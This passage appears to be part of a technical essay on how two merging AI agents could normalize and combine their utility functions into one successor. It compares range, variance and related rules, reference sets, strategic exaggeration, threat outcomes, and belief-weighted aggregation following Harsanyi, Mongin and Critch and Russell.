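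This argument is better than the geometric one because it explains how an agent benefits from having the same variance as everyone else. Its assumptions fit a person who is unsure what decisions she will face and what theories she will come to believe. They fit A and B less well, because A and B have large weights, know each other's utilities, and may face only one decision. At equal weights, variance normalization gives B its favourite outcome and A its worst, and having had the same chance as B of tipping some other decision does not compensate A.

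The assumptions also fail for the list of outcomes in the example. P and P′ get the same total from any mixture of A's and B's goals, so the probabilities can't be spread smoothly over all possible totals. The theorem therefore doesn't cover copies.

### Copies and irrelevant facts

If we take P′ off the list, A's utilities are 10, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 4.71, and B's are 2, 10 and 0, with a standard deviation of 4.32. Under variance normalization P gets 2.58 and Q gets 2.31, so the successor chooses P. Range and the other four rules also choose P. Whether B gets its way under variance normalization therefore depends on whether the list includes P′, which differs from P only in the colour of a distant rock.

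Oddly, adding a copy of A's favourite outcome hurts A. The copy makes A look more demanding, because half of the outcomes now suit it instead of a third. It also makes B look less demanding, because P is close to B's average. With equal weights, two versions of P are enough to switch the decision to Q. With 60–40 weights, two are enough under the median rule, but no number is enough under variance normalization.

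Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* focuses on this sort of problem and describes his work with the three authors. He says they found no rule that was better than the others in every way, and that the crudest one, range, had surprisingly good properties. One of his tests is whether a rule ignores copies, and only range passes it.

Another of his tests concerns facts that nobody cares about. Suppose the successor will face one of two choices, with equal probability. Only A cares about the first, where the better option is worth 10 to A and the other is worth 0. Only B cares about the second, where the options have the same values for B. A plan specifies what the successor will do in each case, so there are four plans. If we count them equally, each agent's expected utility is 5 under two of them and 0 under the other two, so both agents have a standard deviation of 2.5.

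Suppose that whenever the successor faces the first choice, it also learns whether a certain star is red or blue, with equal probability. Neither agent cares which it is. There are now eight plans, including some that choose A's preferred option only if the star is red. These plans are worth 2.5 to A, halfway between the values of the others, so A's standard deviation falls to 1.77 while B's stays at 2.5. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes A's scaled utilities larger, so A's influence grows by 41 percent relative to B's. If the star could have any of a hundred equally likely shades, A would be ten times as influential as B. If there is also a small chance that the successor will face a choice on which the agents disagree, the number of possible shades may determine which option it picks.

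Each agent's range is 5 however many shades there are, and the gap between its best plan and its average plan is always 2.5. The range rule and the two rules based on the mean therefore pass this test. The table summarizes the results, including those for the median rule, which Armstrong did not discuss:

| Rule | Treats a goal and its reverse alike | Ignores copies | Ignores facts nobody cares about |
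|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | no |
| Mean absolute difference | yes | no | no |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | yes | no | no |
| Max minus mean | no | no | yes |
| Mean minus min | no | no | yes |

Armstrong considers the last column a big worry for variance and mean difference. We can always find some irrelevant detail to distinguish, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal or the height of the next animal we see. If such details affect the unit, we can't ignore them and concentrate on what matters.

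Defenders of variance can reply that outcomes need not be weighted equally. If P and P′ split the probability that P had alone, adding P′ changes neither A's variance nor B's. In the star example, we could give zero probability to plans that depend on the star's colour. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* allows unequal probabilities, perhaps based on how complicated each option is. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the decision-maker's prior credences, the probabilities she would give the options before seeing any evidence.

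The assumption that outcomes count equally is doubtful. Armstrong's axioms in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* include symmetry, which says that the labels on the options and the details of how the agent carries them out make no difference. A commenter there objected that real strategies and outcomes have a lot of internal structure, and that some outcomes are much easier to achieve than others, so there is no reason to treat them as interchangeable. If this is right, a rule that depends on probabilities is taking account of a relevant difference between outcomes.

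Splitting the probability among copies doesn't determine how much P, Q and R should each get. Under variance normalization, the successor chooses P if each gets a third, but it chooses Q if P gets more than 5/11 (about 45 percent) and Q and R share the rest equally. A's and B's preferences don't determine these probabilities either, so the agents have to settle them in some other way, and each will know which ones favor it.

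Near-copies are also a problem. Suppose A cares about the colour of the rock after all, but only by a millionth of a unit. P and P′ are no longer copies, so a method that combines only exact copies would count them separately again and switch the decision from P to Q. To avoid such jumps, the agents need a way to measure how similar two outcomes are. The range rule doesn't need one, since changing A's utilities by a millionth of a unit changes A's range by at most about a millionth.

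Range is harder to estimate than variance. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out that an AI usually can't list all its possible actions or plans. It can estimate a variance by drawing options at random, but a random sample will almost never contain the very best and very worst options, which determine the range. Random draws can also miss rare extremes that contribute most of the variance, as they would with Sophie's utilitarian theory, so sampling works best when the extremes are mild.

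### What it is worth to know your own goals

Despite his results, Armstrong was long drawn to max minus mean, because he thinks the quantity is meaningful. An agent that doesn't know its own utility function has no reason to prefer any option, so it may as well choose at random, which gives it its mean utility on average. Once it learns its function, it can choose its best option. Max minus mean is therefore the utility it expects to gain by learning what it wants. For B, this is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and for A it is 10 − 5 = 5. The rule rescales the utilities so that this gain is the same for every agent.

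This gives Armstrong an answer to the objection about goals and their reverses. An agent tries to move the world from a random outcome to its best one and never aims for its worst, so there is a reason to measure from the mean to the best outcome. He sees no similar reason to measure from the mean to the worst. He is uneasy about using the range because it isn't clear why an agent's worst outcome should matter, and he suspects that a rule that depends on it invites extortion.

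It is hard to say what choosing at random means. A random choice is worth 5 to A if P′ is on the list and 3.33 if it isn't. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a later post, acknowledges that a random policy is not well defined. The reading also doesn't show that agents should have the same amount to gain from knowing their goals. The agent that wants the opposite of what B wants would get 6.5 out of a possible 10 from a random choice. Because it has little left to gain, the rule scales up its utilities, which is why it overpowers B.

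### Exaggeration

So far we have assumed that the agents report their utilities truthfully. *Comparing Utilities* (Habryka, 2020) reproduces parts of an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski that compares range and variance on this point. Under the range rule, an agent that has a favourite outcome and also quite likes another may gain by hiding its liking for the second. In the running example, P beats Q by 1.2 to 1 at equal weights. If B reports 0 for P instead of 0.2, P's total drops to 1 and B gets a tie instead of a loss.

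Demski believes that in the extreme, each agent would pick a threshold and report 1 for everything above it and 0 for everything below. Range voting would then turn into approval voting, in which voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. Agents that can't lie about their preferences have an incentive to make them all-or-nothing in the same way. Demski suggests that black-and-white thinking in politics may be an analogue of this.

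In a small group, the threshold strategy isn't always best. Suppose you value three candidates at 10, 5 and 0. The other voters' totals for them are either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, but you don't know which. If you honestly score the candidates 1, 0.5 and 0, your favourite wins in the first case and your second choice wins in the second. No ballot of only ones and zeros achieves both.

Variance normalization discourages exaggeration, because pushing utilities to the extremes increases their variance and the rule then scales them all down. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed in 2013 that it makes honesty the best strategy under certain conditions, which Demski summarizes as everyone agreeing on how probable the different outcomes are. The proof considers how an agent's report could tip a decision. Suppose B has no idea which two outcomes will be in close contention. If it reports a gap r between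 two outcomes whose true gap is d, its chance of tipping a decision between them is proportional to r, and its gain from doing so is d. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to the sum of r × d over all pairs. Variance normalization fixes the sum of r², and for a fixed sum of squares, the sum of r × d is largest when the reported gaps are proportional to the true ones.

B could report its utilities honestly or exaggerate by giving P and P′ a utility of 0. On a suitable scale, the honest report is worth 7.68 to B under variance normalization, and the exaggerated one 7.51. Under the range rule, the honest report is worth 5.9 and the exaggerated one 6.5. The mean-difference and median rules also reward exaggeration, because they limit the total size of the reported gaps or deviations, not the total of their squares. Under the median rule, B does best by putting all its reported utility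 on Q.

However, this protection disappears when the agents know which outcomes are in contention. If A can see that the choice is between P and Q and that R has no chance, it can gain influence over that choice by lying about R. Under variance normalization with equal weights, Q wins by 2.60 to 2.52 if both agents are honest. But suppose A claims to like R as much as P, so that its reported utilities are 10 for P, P′ and R and 0 for Q. The standard deviation of its utilities falls from 5 to 4.33, which widens its normalized gap between P and Q, and P wins by 2.83 to 2.60.

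If B also exaggerates by reporting 0 for P, all four outcomes have a total of 2.31, so the successor might bring about R, the worst outcome for both agents. Under the range rule, A has nothing to gain from lying, and B's exaggeration leads only to a tie between P, P′ and Q.

This fits a warning that Demski received from Jameson Quinn, whom he describes as LessWrong's resident expert on voting theory. Quinn said that the assumption of shared beliefs is far from true in practice, and that variance normalization encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting compared with other normalizations. He added that a voting method should ultimately be judged by the quality of its outcomes, not by its resistance to strategy. Demski did not understand Quinn's full justification, but he came away thinking that range normalization was probably better in practice, since approval voting is a fairly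 good method. Quinn is right in the running example, but the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

No acceptable normalization is wholly immune to lying. Similarly, for elections in which voters rank the candidates, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem essentially rules out reasonable methods that nobody can manipulate. *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, by Halpern, Li and Procaccia, reports that the impossibility remains when voters are uncertain about each other's preferences, if they believe that the others' rankings are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Variance normalization avoids the impossibility only by requiring agents to report strengths of preference as well as rankings, and by assuming that no agent knows where the contest will be close. That assumption will usually fail for two agents that know each other well enough to plan a merger.

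## Over which outcomes should the scale be measured?

A and B can't measure a range or a spread until they agree on a reference set, the list of outcomes to measure it over. So far the list has been P, P′, Q and R. R is an odd choice because both agents prefer P to R, so no successor that respects unanimity would bring R about.

Suppose A has a weight of 0.45 and B a weight of 0.55. Range normalization gives these totals with R on the list and without it (P′ always scores the same as P):

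| Outcome | A | B, with R listed | Total | B, without R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

With R on the list, the step from P to Q covers 80 percent of B's scale, and the successor chooses P. Without R, P becomes B's worst outcome, so the same step covers the whole scale and the successor chooses Q. R matters because comparing P with it shows how much B minds getting P.

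Measures of spread have the same problem. Under variance normalization with equal weights, the successor chooses Q when all four outcomes are on the list but is indifferent between P and Q when R is removed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that a rule that leads to Pareto-optimal results can be independent of irrelevant alternatives only if it lets one utility function dictate.

### Setting the scale afresh for each decision

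One approach is to measure the scale over only the options available at the moment of choice. Sen called rules of this kind narrow, in contrast to broad rules, which cover all the options someone might ever face. Lockhart's principle for moral theories is narrow.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that narrow rules can lead a person in a circle. Their proof uses three options, which we can call X, Y and Z, and three theories:

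| Credence in the theory | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only two options are available, a narrow rule gives every theory the same gap between the better one and the worse one, however large or small the gap was before. The person therefore picks whichever option has more credence behind it:

- Between X and Y, she picks Y by 0.7 to 0.3.
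- Between Y and Z, she picks Z by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between Z and X, she picks X by 0.6 to 0.4.

Anyone who knew this could offer her Y for X, then Z for Y, then X for Z, charging a small fee each time, and she would end up with X again, having paid three fees. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the cycle as a reason to reject narrow rules, though not necessarily a decisive one.

The cycle disappears if she sets the scale once, over all three options. The scores are 0, 1 and 2 under every theory, so all the theories get the same unit, and the credence-weighted totals are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z. Z beats X because it scores two points higher under the theory with a credence of 0.4, while X scores only one point higher under each of the other theories.

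The authors give more importance to the argument that a narrow rule can't treat a decision as mattering more to one theory than to another. Whether to tell a lie might be a minor question for a utilitarian and a major one for a Kantian, but a narrow rule gives it the same stakes for both. The same would happen in a merger. Suppose the weights are 60–40 in A's favor, and the successor must choose between two options on which A and B disagree. The options differ by a thousandth of A's overall range and half of B's. A narrow range rule stretches both gaps to 1, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. On a broad scale, B wins by 0.2 to 0.0006.

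Two agents can't produce the cycle, because the one with the larger weight wins every choice between two options on which they disagree. But the other agent then loses all of these choices, however strong its preferences are.

A and B can fix the successor's utility function once, when they build it, instead of rescaling at every decision. An agent that maximizes one fixed function doesn't make cyclical choices. The proof is therefore a reason not to build a successor that renormalizes as it goes along, but it doesn't show how many outcomes to include when setting the scale.

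### What a broad set costs

Sepielli suggested measuring the scale over every conceivable option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this, partly because the value of an option can depend on what else is available. Peitler and Schlag retell an example of Sen's in which someone is happy to take an apple from a basket of two but would leave the last one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would instead find the range (or variance) within each set of options the person might face and average the results, giving more weight to likelier sets.

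In the running example, B's range is 10 when R is available and 8 when it isn't, so B's average range is between the two. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the successor chooses Q if R is unavailable more than one time in nine.

The authors concede that a broad scale is much harder to use than a narrow one, because you need to know roughly where an option falls among all those you could ever have, and often you don't. They answer that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a procedure for reaching it. A and B can't give this answer, because they have to write an actual number into the successor.

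MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also have to decide when to fix the probabilities. If a person used her current beliefs, the scale would shift every time she learned something, and she might choose an option knowing that she would regret it as soon as the scale moved. They therefore use her prior credences, which never change.

A scale fixed in advance can have drastic effects later. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* imagines normalizing total utilitarianism against another view while unsure how large the universe is. If the universe turns out to be larger than expected, you put almost all your effort into total utilitarianism, and if smaller, almost none. Armstrong considered a separate normalization for each possible size, but noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. Two agents planning a merger might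 welcome the drastic effect, because each would get its way in the worlds where it had more at stake.

### Outcomes that nobody can bring about

Suppose A also cares whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. An odd number is worth 90 to it, on top of the 10 it gets from P. Nobody can find out the number or change it. But if the list includes every conceivable outcome, A's utilities now run from 0 to 100, and the step from Q to P shrinks from the whole of A's scale to a tenth of it. With weights of 60–40 in A's favor, the successor used to choose P by 0.68 to 0.4. Now, if the number of stars is even, it chooses Q by 0.4 to 0.14. If the number is odd, both totals rise by the same amount, so it still chooses Q.

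A's interest in stars doesn't change its prospects in a war, so A has no reason to accept a smaller say in the merger. If the agents used this list, A would do better to get rid of that interest before merging. A may care little about P compared with what it cares about most, but that might be relevant if we were judging how well off A is, not how much say it should have.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* avoids the problem by listing the agent's possible plans, or policies, instead of outcomes, because the agent controls its plans. If the chance of an odd number is one half whatever the successor does, the wish adds 45 to the expected utility of every plan, and A's range is 10 again. If some plan could raise that chance by one percentage point, A's best expected utility would rise by at most 0.9. Wishes that the successor can't influence therefore have no effect on the scale, and wishes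 that it can barely influence have a small one.

A commenter on that post still objected to range normalization because it would let remote hypothetical situations determine our behaviour. Armstrong replied that the rule was less foolish when applied to the expected utility of policies than when applied to the best and worst things that could happen. However, the worst policy still sets the bottom of the scale, even though nobody would ever carry it out.

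### Two ways around Arrow's theorem

Peitler and Schlag show that the choice between available and possible options corresponds to a choice between two of Arrow's conditions. They imagine a planner who ranks the options on a menu, which contains whatever is available out of a larger, finite set of possible options. The planner ranks gambles by expected utility, respects unanimity, and ignores who holds which preferences. Arrow's framework adds two conditions:

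- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of the menu doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options that are off the menu.
- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the planner ranks the rest. Arrow assumed this without stating it as a condition.

No rule meets all of these requirements. Suppose that only P and Q are on the menu. The planner may consider only that A prefers P and B prefers Q, so it has no grounds for ranking either above the other. By menu independence, P and Q remain tied when other options are added. The same reasoning applies to Q and P+, an outcome slightly better than P for both agents. Since P and P+ are each tied with Q, the planner would have to rank them equally, although both agents prefer P+.

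To escape, Peitler and Schlag weaken one condition at a time. They call an option comparable to a set if each person rates it equal to some gamble over that set, where different people may need different gambles. An outcome worth 5 to both A and B is comparable to P and Q. R is not, because B likes it less than either. Their two theorems are:

- If we keep the independence condition but apply menu independence only to the removal of comparable options, the planner must add up range-normalized utilities, with the range taken over the menu.
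- If we keep menu independence but apply the independence condition only to comparable options, the planner must add them up with the range taken over all possible options.

If R is possible but not available, the first rule ranks P and Q equally, and the second prefers P by 1.2 to 1.

The proof of the first theorem shows why the weights are equal. If we add an outcome that is best for A and worst for B, it is the reverse of Q. If these two were the only options, they would be mirror images, and the planner would be indifferent between them. Every other outcome is comparable to these two, so adding the others to the menu doesn't change the indifference. A weighted sum of zero-one utilities ranks the two equally only if the weights are equal.

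Both theorems assume at least eight options when there are two agents. Peitler and Schlag also show that other rules meet the conditions when there are fewer than five options, so the conditions don't single out either rule in the running example, which has four outcomes.

### Which options should a planner consider?

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the case for looking beyond the menu with an example from the economist Pearce. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, which seems to favour x. We then learn that each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has an illness that y would cure but that would cause a long and terrifying death under x.

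If the range covers only x and y, x scores 4 and y scores 1. But we can also include four hypothetical options, in each of which one of the other children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. An extra toy then takes up only a tiny part of each child's scale, because it matters so little compared with staying alive. As a result, y scores close to 5, while x still scores 4.

The example counts against Peitler and Schlag's own menu rule, which would choose x. They recommend the rule for bargaining, where the menu contains only the options that nobody considers worse than no agreement. If the fifth child would be cured without an agreement, x wouldn't be on the menu. For policymaking, they recommend the range over all possible options, partly because it keeps a series of yes-or-no decisions consistent. They warn that a planner who could tailor the set to each application could justify almost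 any choice.

Even a set of "all possible options" has to stop somewhere. In one of their applications, a monopolist sells to students and adults, and a policymaker decides whether it may charge the groups different prices. It would charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. Production costs nothing, so they count all prices from zero upwards as possible. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay:

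| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students, normalized | Adults, normalized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Price of zero | $40,000 | $245,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the groups are equally large, the range rule favours separate prices, although a single price gives buyers more surplus in dollars. The two policies tie if we measure the scales over those policies alone. If we also included subsidies that pushed prices below zero, both scales would stretch, and the students' scale would stretch more.

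### Leaving out dominated outcomes

An outcome is dominated if it isn't Pareto-optimal when gambles count as alternatives. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) measure each person's range over the undominated outcomes only. They want to compare, across situations, how far outcomes fall short of the best one. In the running example, the undominated outcomes are P, P′, Q and the gambles between them, so A's range is still 10 but B's runs from 2 to 10. P and Q both have an average score of 0.5. R scores 0 for A and −0.25 for B, an average of −0.125, which is 0.625 below the best.

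Gonczarowski and Segev derive this measure from six conditions, which determine it completely except for the unit of the shortfall. One condition, a form of independence, requires that removing options not change the differences in shortfall between the rest, as long as everyone's best outcome and worst undominated outcome remain as good for them as before. Together, the conditions imply that adding or removing dominated options doesn't affect the result. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Arrow criticized the range rule over all alternatives as "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because it lacks this property.

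The property protects the agents from threats. Suppose A builds a device that would badly harm B without benefiting A, an outcome worth 0 to A and −40 to B. If the list includes this outcome, B's range grows from 10 to 50, and the step from P to Q falls from 80 percent of B's scale to 16 percent. A then needs a weight of only 14 percent to get P, without having to use the device or even mention it. If the list leaves out dominated outcomes, the device has no effect, because both agents prefer P to that outcome.

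Some threats are not dominated, though. If the device also gave A slightly more than P does, say 10.1, no alternative would be at least as good for A, so the outcome would stay on the list. B's range would be 50 again, and A would need a weight of only about 14 percent to get P.

### What each agent would do if it were in charge

Armstrong came to a similar idea in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. He had favoured max minus mean, but the random policy behind it includes options that no agent would consider. He replaced it with a random dictator. We draw one agent, with probabilities equal to the weights, and let it choose its favourite outcome. Each agent's unit is the gap between its own favourite and what it can expect from this draw:

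normalized utility = utility / (utility of own favourite − expected utility under a random dictator)

At equal weights, A expects 5 from the draw, so its gap is 5. B expects 6, so its gap is 4. P and Q tie, since P scores 10/5 + 2/4 = 2.5 and Q scores 0 + 10/4 = 2.5. Neither R nor the copy P′ affects this result.

Two agents with equal weights always get this tie. The draw picks each agent's favourite with probability one half, so each agent's gap is half the difference between its utilities for the two favourites. Scaling by these gaps is equivalent to range normalization over the two favourites alone. Each agent then scores 1 for its own favourite and 0 for the other's, so both outcomes total 1, however much either agent cares. If the weights are unequal, range normalization over the two favourites picks the favourite of the agent with the larger weight.

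For two agents, Gonczarowski and Segev's range gives the same scale. Along the edge of the graph from P to Q, one agent can gain only if the other loses, so each agent's worst undominated outcome is the other's favourite. If an agent has several favourites, it must pick the one the other likes best. With three or more agents, the two methods can differ, because a compromise between two agents may be worse for the third than either of their favourites.

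Armstrong noticed that his version counts the weights twice. At 60–40, A is the more likely dictator, so it expects 6 from the draw and its gap is only 4, while B expects 5.2 and has a gap of 4.8. The step from Q to P is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to A, and the step back is worth 8/4.8 = 1.67 to B. Multiplying by the weights gives 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25 to 1, as if the weights had been about 69–31. Similarly, agents with similar goals reinforce one another's advantage over an outsider. Armstrong found that the obvious repairs make the result jump when some quantity reaches zero, and he wasn't sure how serious the problem was. Two agents can avoid the double counting by drawing the dictator with even odds and applying the weights only at the end.

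A comment on *Combining individual preference utility functions* proposes a related rule based on what is at stake in a random dictatorship. One advantage the commenter lists is that dominated options, which they equate with threats, don't change it. But an agent can still cheat if it can choose which outcome to submit as its favourite. As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, it could give up a little of its own utility to submit an outcome that is terrible for the others, which would widen their gaps and shrink their influence.

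### Which set would both agents accept?

A and B can each work out which list suits them. In the running example, the list determines how much weight A needs to get P:

| Reference set | A's range | B's range | Weight A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 10 | 10 | 44% |
| Undominated outcomes, or the two favourites | 10 | 8 | 50% |
| All four, plus A's device | 10 | 50 | 14% |
| All four, plus A's wish about the stars | 100 | 10 | 89% |

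Each agent benefits from widening the other's utility range, so A wants the list to include outcomes that are terrible for B, and B wants it to include outcomes that A longs for but can't have.

Both agents have a reason to leave out outcomes the successor can't bring about, since neither gives up anything it could have received. The case for leaving out dominated outcomes is weaker for an agent that already benefits from one, as A does from R. But if such outcomes counted, both agents would have an incentive to put resources into devices like A's before negotiating. Agreeing to ignore them removes that incentive, and the agreement is easiest to reach before either side is ahead. If A could inflict R on B in a war, that would affect what B gets without a merger, and A can bring it up when they bargain over the weights.

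That leaves the gap between the two agents' favourite outcomes, as each agent values them. For rivals, this is the difference between ruling alone and being ruled by the other, so it is what each would win or lose in a war that destroyed nothing and left one side in complete control. An agent's unit then depends on what the two are fighting over, not on remote hopes or on terrible outcomes that neither side wants.

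The two favourites tie on this scale, so the weights decide between them, but the unit still matters for outcomes in between. Suppose the successor could also bring about a compromise worth 7 to each agent. A scores 0.7 for it, and B scores (7 − 2)/8 = 0.625. At weights of 60–40, the compromise gets 0.67 and beats P, which gets 0.6. At 70–30, it gets 0.68 and loses to P, which gets 0.7. A successor with many decisions to make will have many such compromises to choose from, because it can follow A in some and B in others. Each decision then counts according to how much of the difference between the two favourite plans depends on it.

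## What if the agents also disagree about the facts?

So far, A and B have agreed on all probabilities, but rivals who gathered their information separately may disagree. Their beliefs affect the scale, because a rule like variance normalization weights each outcome by its probability. Beliefs also matter after the agents have fixed the scale, because two agents can disagree about where a plan will lead.

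### Whose probabilities set the scale?

Suppose A and B agree on equal weights and variance normalization, and count each outcome by the probability that it would happen without a merger. A gives P and P′ together a probability of 60 percent, and Q and R 20 percent each. B gives P and P′ together 30 percent, and Q and R 35 percent each. As before, the successor chooses Q if B's standard deviation is less than 0.8 times A's.

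| Probabilities used | A's standard deviation | B's standard deviation | B's ÷ A's | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 4.90 | 3.49 | 0.71 | Q |
| B's | 4.58 | 4.40 | 0.96 | P |
| Average of the two | 4.97 | 4.00 | 0.803 | P, narrowly |
| Each agent's own | 4.90 | 4.40 | 0.90 | P |

Each agent does better under the other's probabilities. A's confidence in P hurts A, because P is close to the middle of B's utilities. The more probable P is, the smaller B's spread, and the more the rule scales B up. A would therefore gain by pretending to be pessimistic. If each agent's spread is measured with its own probabilities, neither has to accept the other's, but the rule loses its best justification, because the proof that equal variances give equal influence applies only when everybody has the same probabilities.

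The range over a fixed list of outcomes doesn't depend on probabilities, but the average range that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed does. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the successor chose Q if R was unavailable more than one time in nine. If A thinks R is unavailable one time in twenty and B thinks it is unavailable half the time, the successor will choose P if it uses A's estimate and Q if it uses B's.

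### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem is about gambles whose probabilities everybody accepts. Suppose A is 80 percent sure that a distant planet has water, and B is 80 percent sure that it doesn't. The successor will find out before it acts. It can either bring about the compromise from the last section, which is worth 7 to each agent, or bring about P if there is water and Q if there isn't, which amounts to a bet. A expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the bet, and B expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so both prefer it to the compromise.

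Both agents prefer the bet to the compromise because each expects to win, but no single probability of water would justify both preferences. If that probability is x, the bet is worth 10x to A and 10 − 8x to B. A should prefer it to the compromise only if x is above 0.7, and B only if x is below 0.375. A successor that put x at one half would value the bet at 5 for A and 6 for B. It would choose the compromise however it weighted their utilities, although both agents want the bet.

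Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that this conflict arises in general when each member, and the group itself, maximizes expected utility using its own probabilities. If the group must follow its members whenever they are unanimous, then under some technical conditions its preferences must be those of one member, a dictator. If the group must also prefer one option to another whenever some members do and nobody disagrees, even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator may be indifferent where someone else is not. The conflict disappears if all the members have the same beliefs or the same utility function.

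With two agents, we can see why. To respect unanimity, the successor has to rank plans by a weighted sum of what each agent expects, for the same reason as in Harsanyi's theorem. If the weights are a and b, a plan's score is

a × (0.8 × A's utility if there is water + 0.2 × A's utility if there isn't) + b × (0.2 × B's utility if there is water + 0.8 × B's utility if there isn't)

If there is water, A's utility has weight 0.8a and B's has weight 0.2b. If there isn't, the weights are 0.2a and 0.8b. A successor with one utility function would trade A's utility against B's at the same rate in both cases. Here A's weight relative to B's is sixteen times as large when there is water, so the two rates match only if a or b is zero.

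Mongin later argued that a group may ignore this kind of unanimity, which he called spurious, because its members agree for incompatible reasons. His argument has some force for a planner responsible for both parties, who knows that the bet leaves one of them with less than 7 whatever the facts turn out to be. A and B know this too, but each thinks the other will probably lose, and each judges the merger by its own beliefs. If the successor turned down the bet, both would expect to do worse than they could have done.

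### Weights that follow the evidence

The other way out is to keep unanimity and give up the single utility function. Critch and Russell (2017) worked out in *Servant of Many Masters* what the successor must then do for the parties it serves, which they call its principals. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

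No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is less than one third, Bob gets it all. In between, the robot cuts the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could use the colour to choose between two of these actions, but one of the principals would still expect at most 20.

The rule for the weights takes a few lines to derive. What A expects from a plan is a sum over everything the successor might observe:

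A's expected utility = sum over observations of (A's probability for the observation × what A expects after it)

The same goes for B. Putting both into the weighted sum gives

total = sum over observations of (a × A's probability × what A expects afterwards + b × B's probability × what B expects afterwards)

The successor acts after it has seen the observation, so it can maximize each bracket separately. Within a bracket, each agent's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the successor then observed. (Each probability takes the successor's own past actions as given, so an agent gets no credit for predicting those.)

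Suppose A and B start with equal weights and the successor finds water, to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. P then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and beats the compromise at 7. If there is no water, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and Q beats the compromise by 8 to 7. So the successor carries out the bet. With fixed equal weights, it would choose the compromise in both cases. If the successor finds water and then observes a second event to which A gave 0.8 and B gave 0.2, the weights move to about 0.94 and 0.06.

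If both agents give the same probability to every observation, the ratio of the weights never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, their successor must keep both sets, because it has to judge how well each action serves A by A's beliefs and how well it serves B by B's.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes the successor as acting as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in, one where A's beliefs are correct and A's goals are the right ones to pursue, and one where B's are. Critch calls this pairing a fiction, since finding water is no evidence that P is better than Q. He adds that a person who behaved this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

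Desai, Critch and Russell built such an agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and tested it in a small grid world that simulates a frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach one square and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach a different square and believed that each move had a 0.2 probability of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second principal's square. Each successful move multiplied that principal's relative weight by 0.8, so after eight moves it had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). The agent then turned towards the other square. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had assigned that outcome zero probability, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

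A losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation, so Desai and colleagues also estimated what the second principal, who lost, expected at each step. They did this by simulating the rest of the run 100 times under that principal's beliefs. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. An owner of a shared robot could end the cooperation then, but A and B would already have handed everything over to the successor, so the loser of their bet could not withdraw.

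### The unit still has to come from somewhere

The agents' utilities still need a common scale when the weights shift. Suppose B's utilities are ten times larger. If the successor finds water, the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, but P now scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, the compromise scores 19.6 and Q scores 20. The successor brings about Q whether or not there is water, so A gets nothing from winning its bet.

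Later observations cannot correct the mistake, because they are evidence about water, not about how B's utilities compare with A's. On the original numbers, the ratio of A's influence to B's is 1 to 1 at the start, 4 to 1 after A's first success and 16 to 1 after its second. On the larger numbers, it is 0.1 to 1, 0.4 to 1 and 1.6 to 1, a tenth of what it should be at each stage. A run of successes could offset the tenfold error, but those gains would only bring A to where it should have started.

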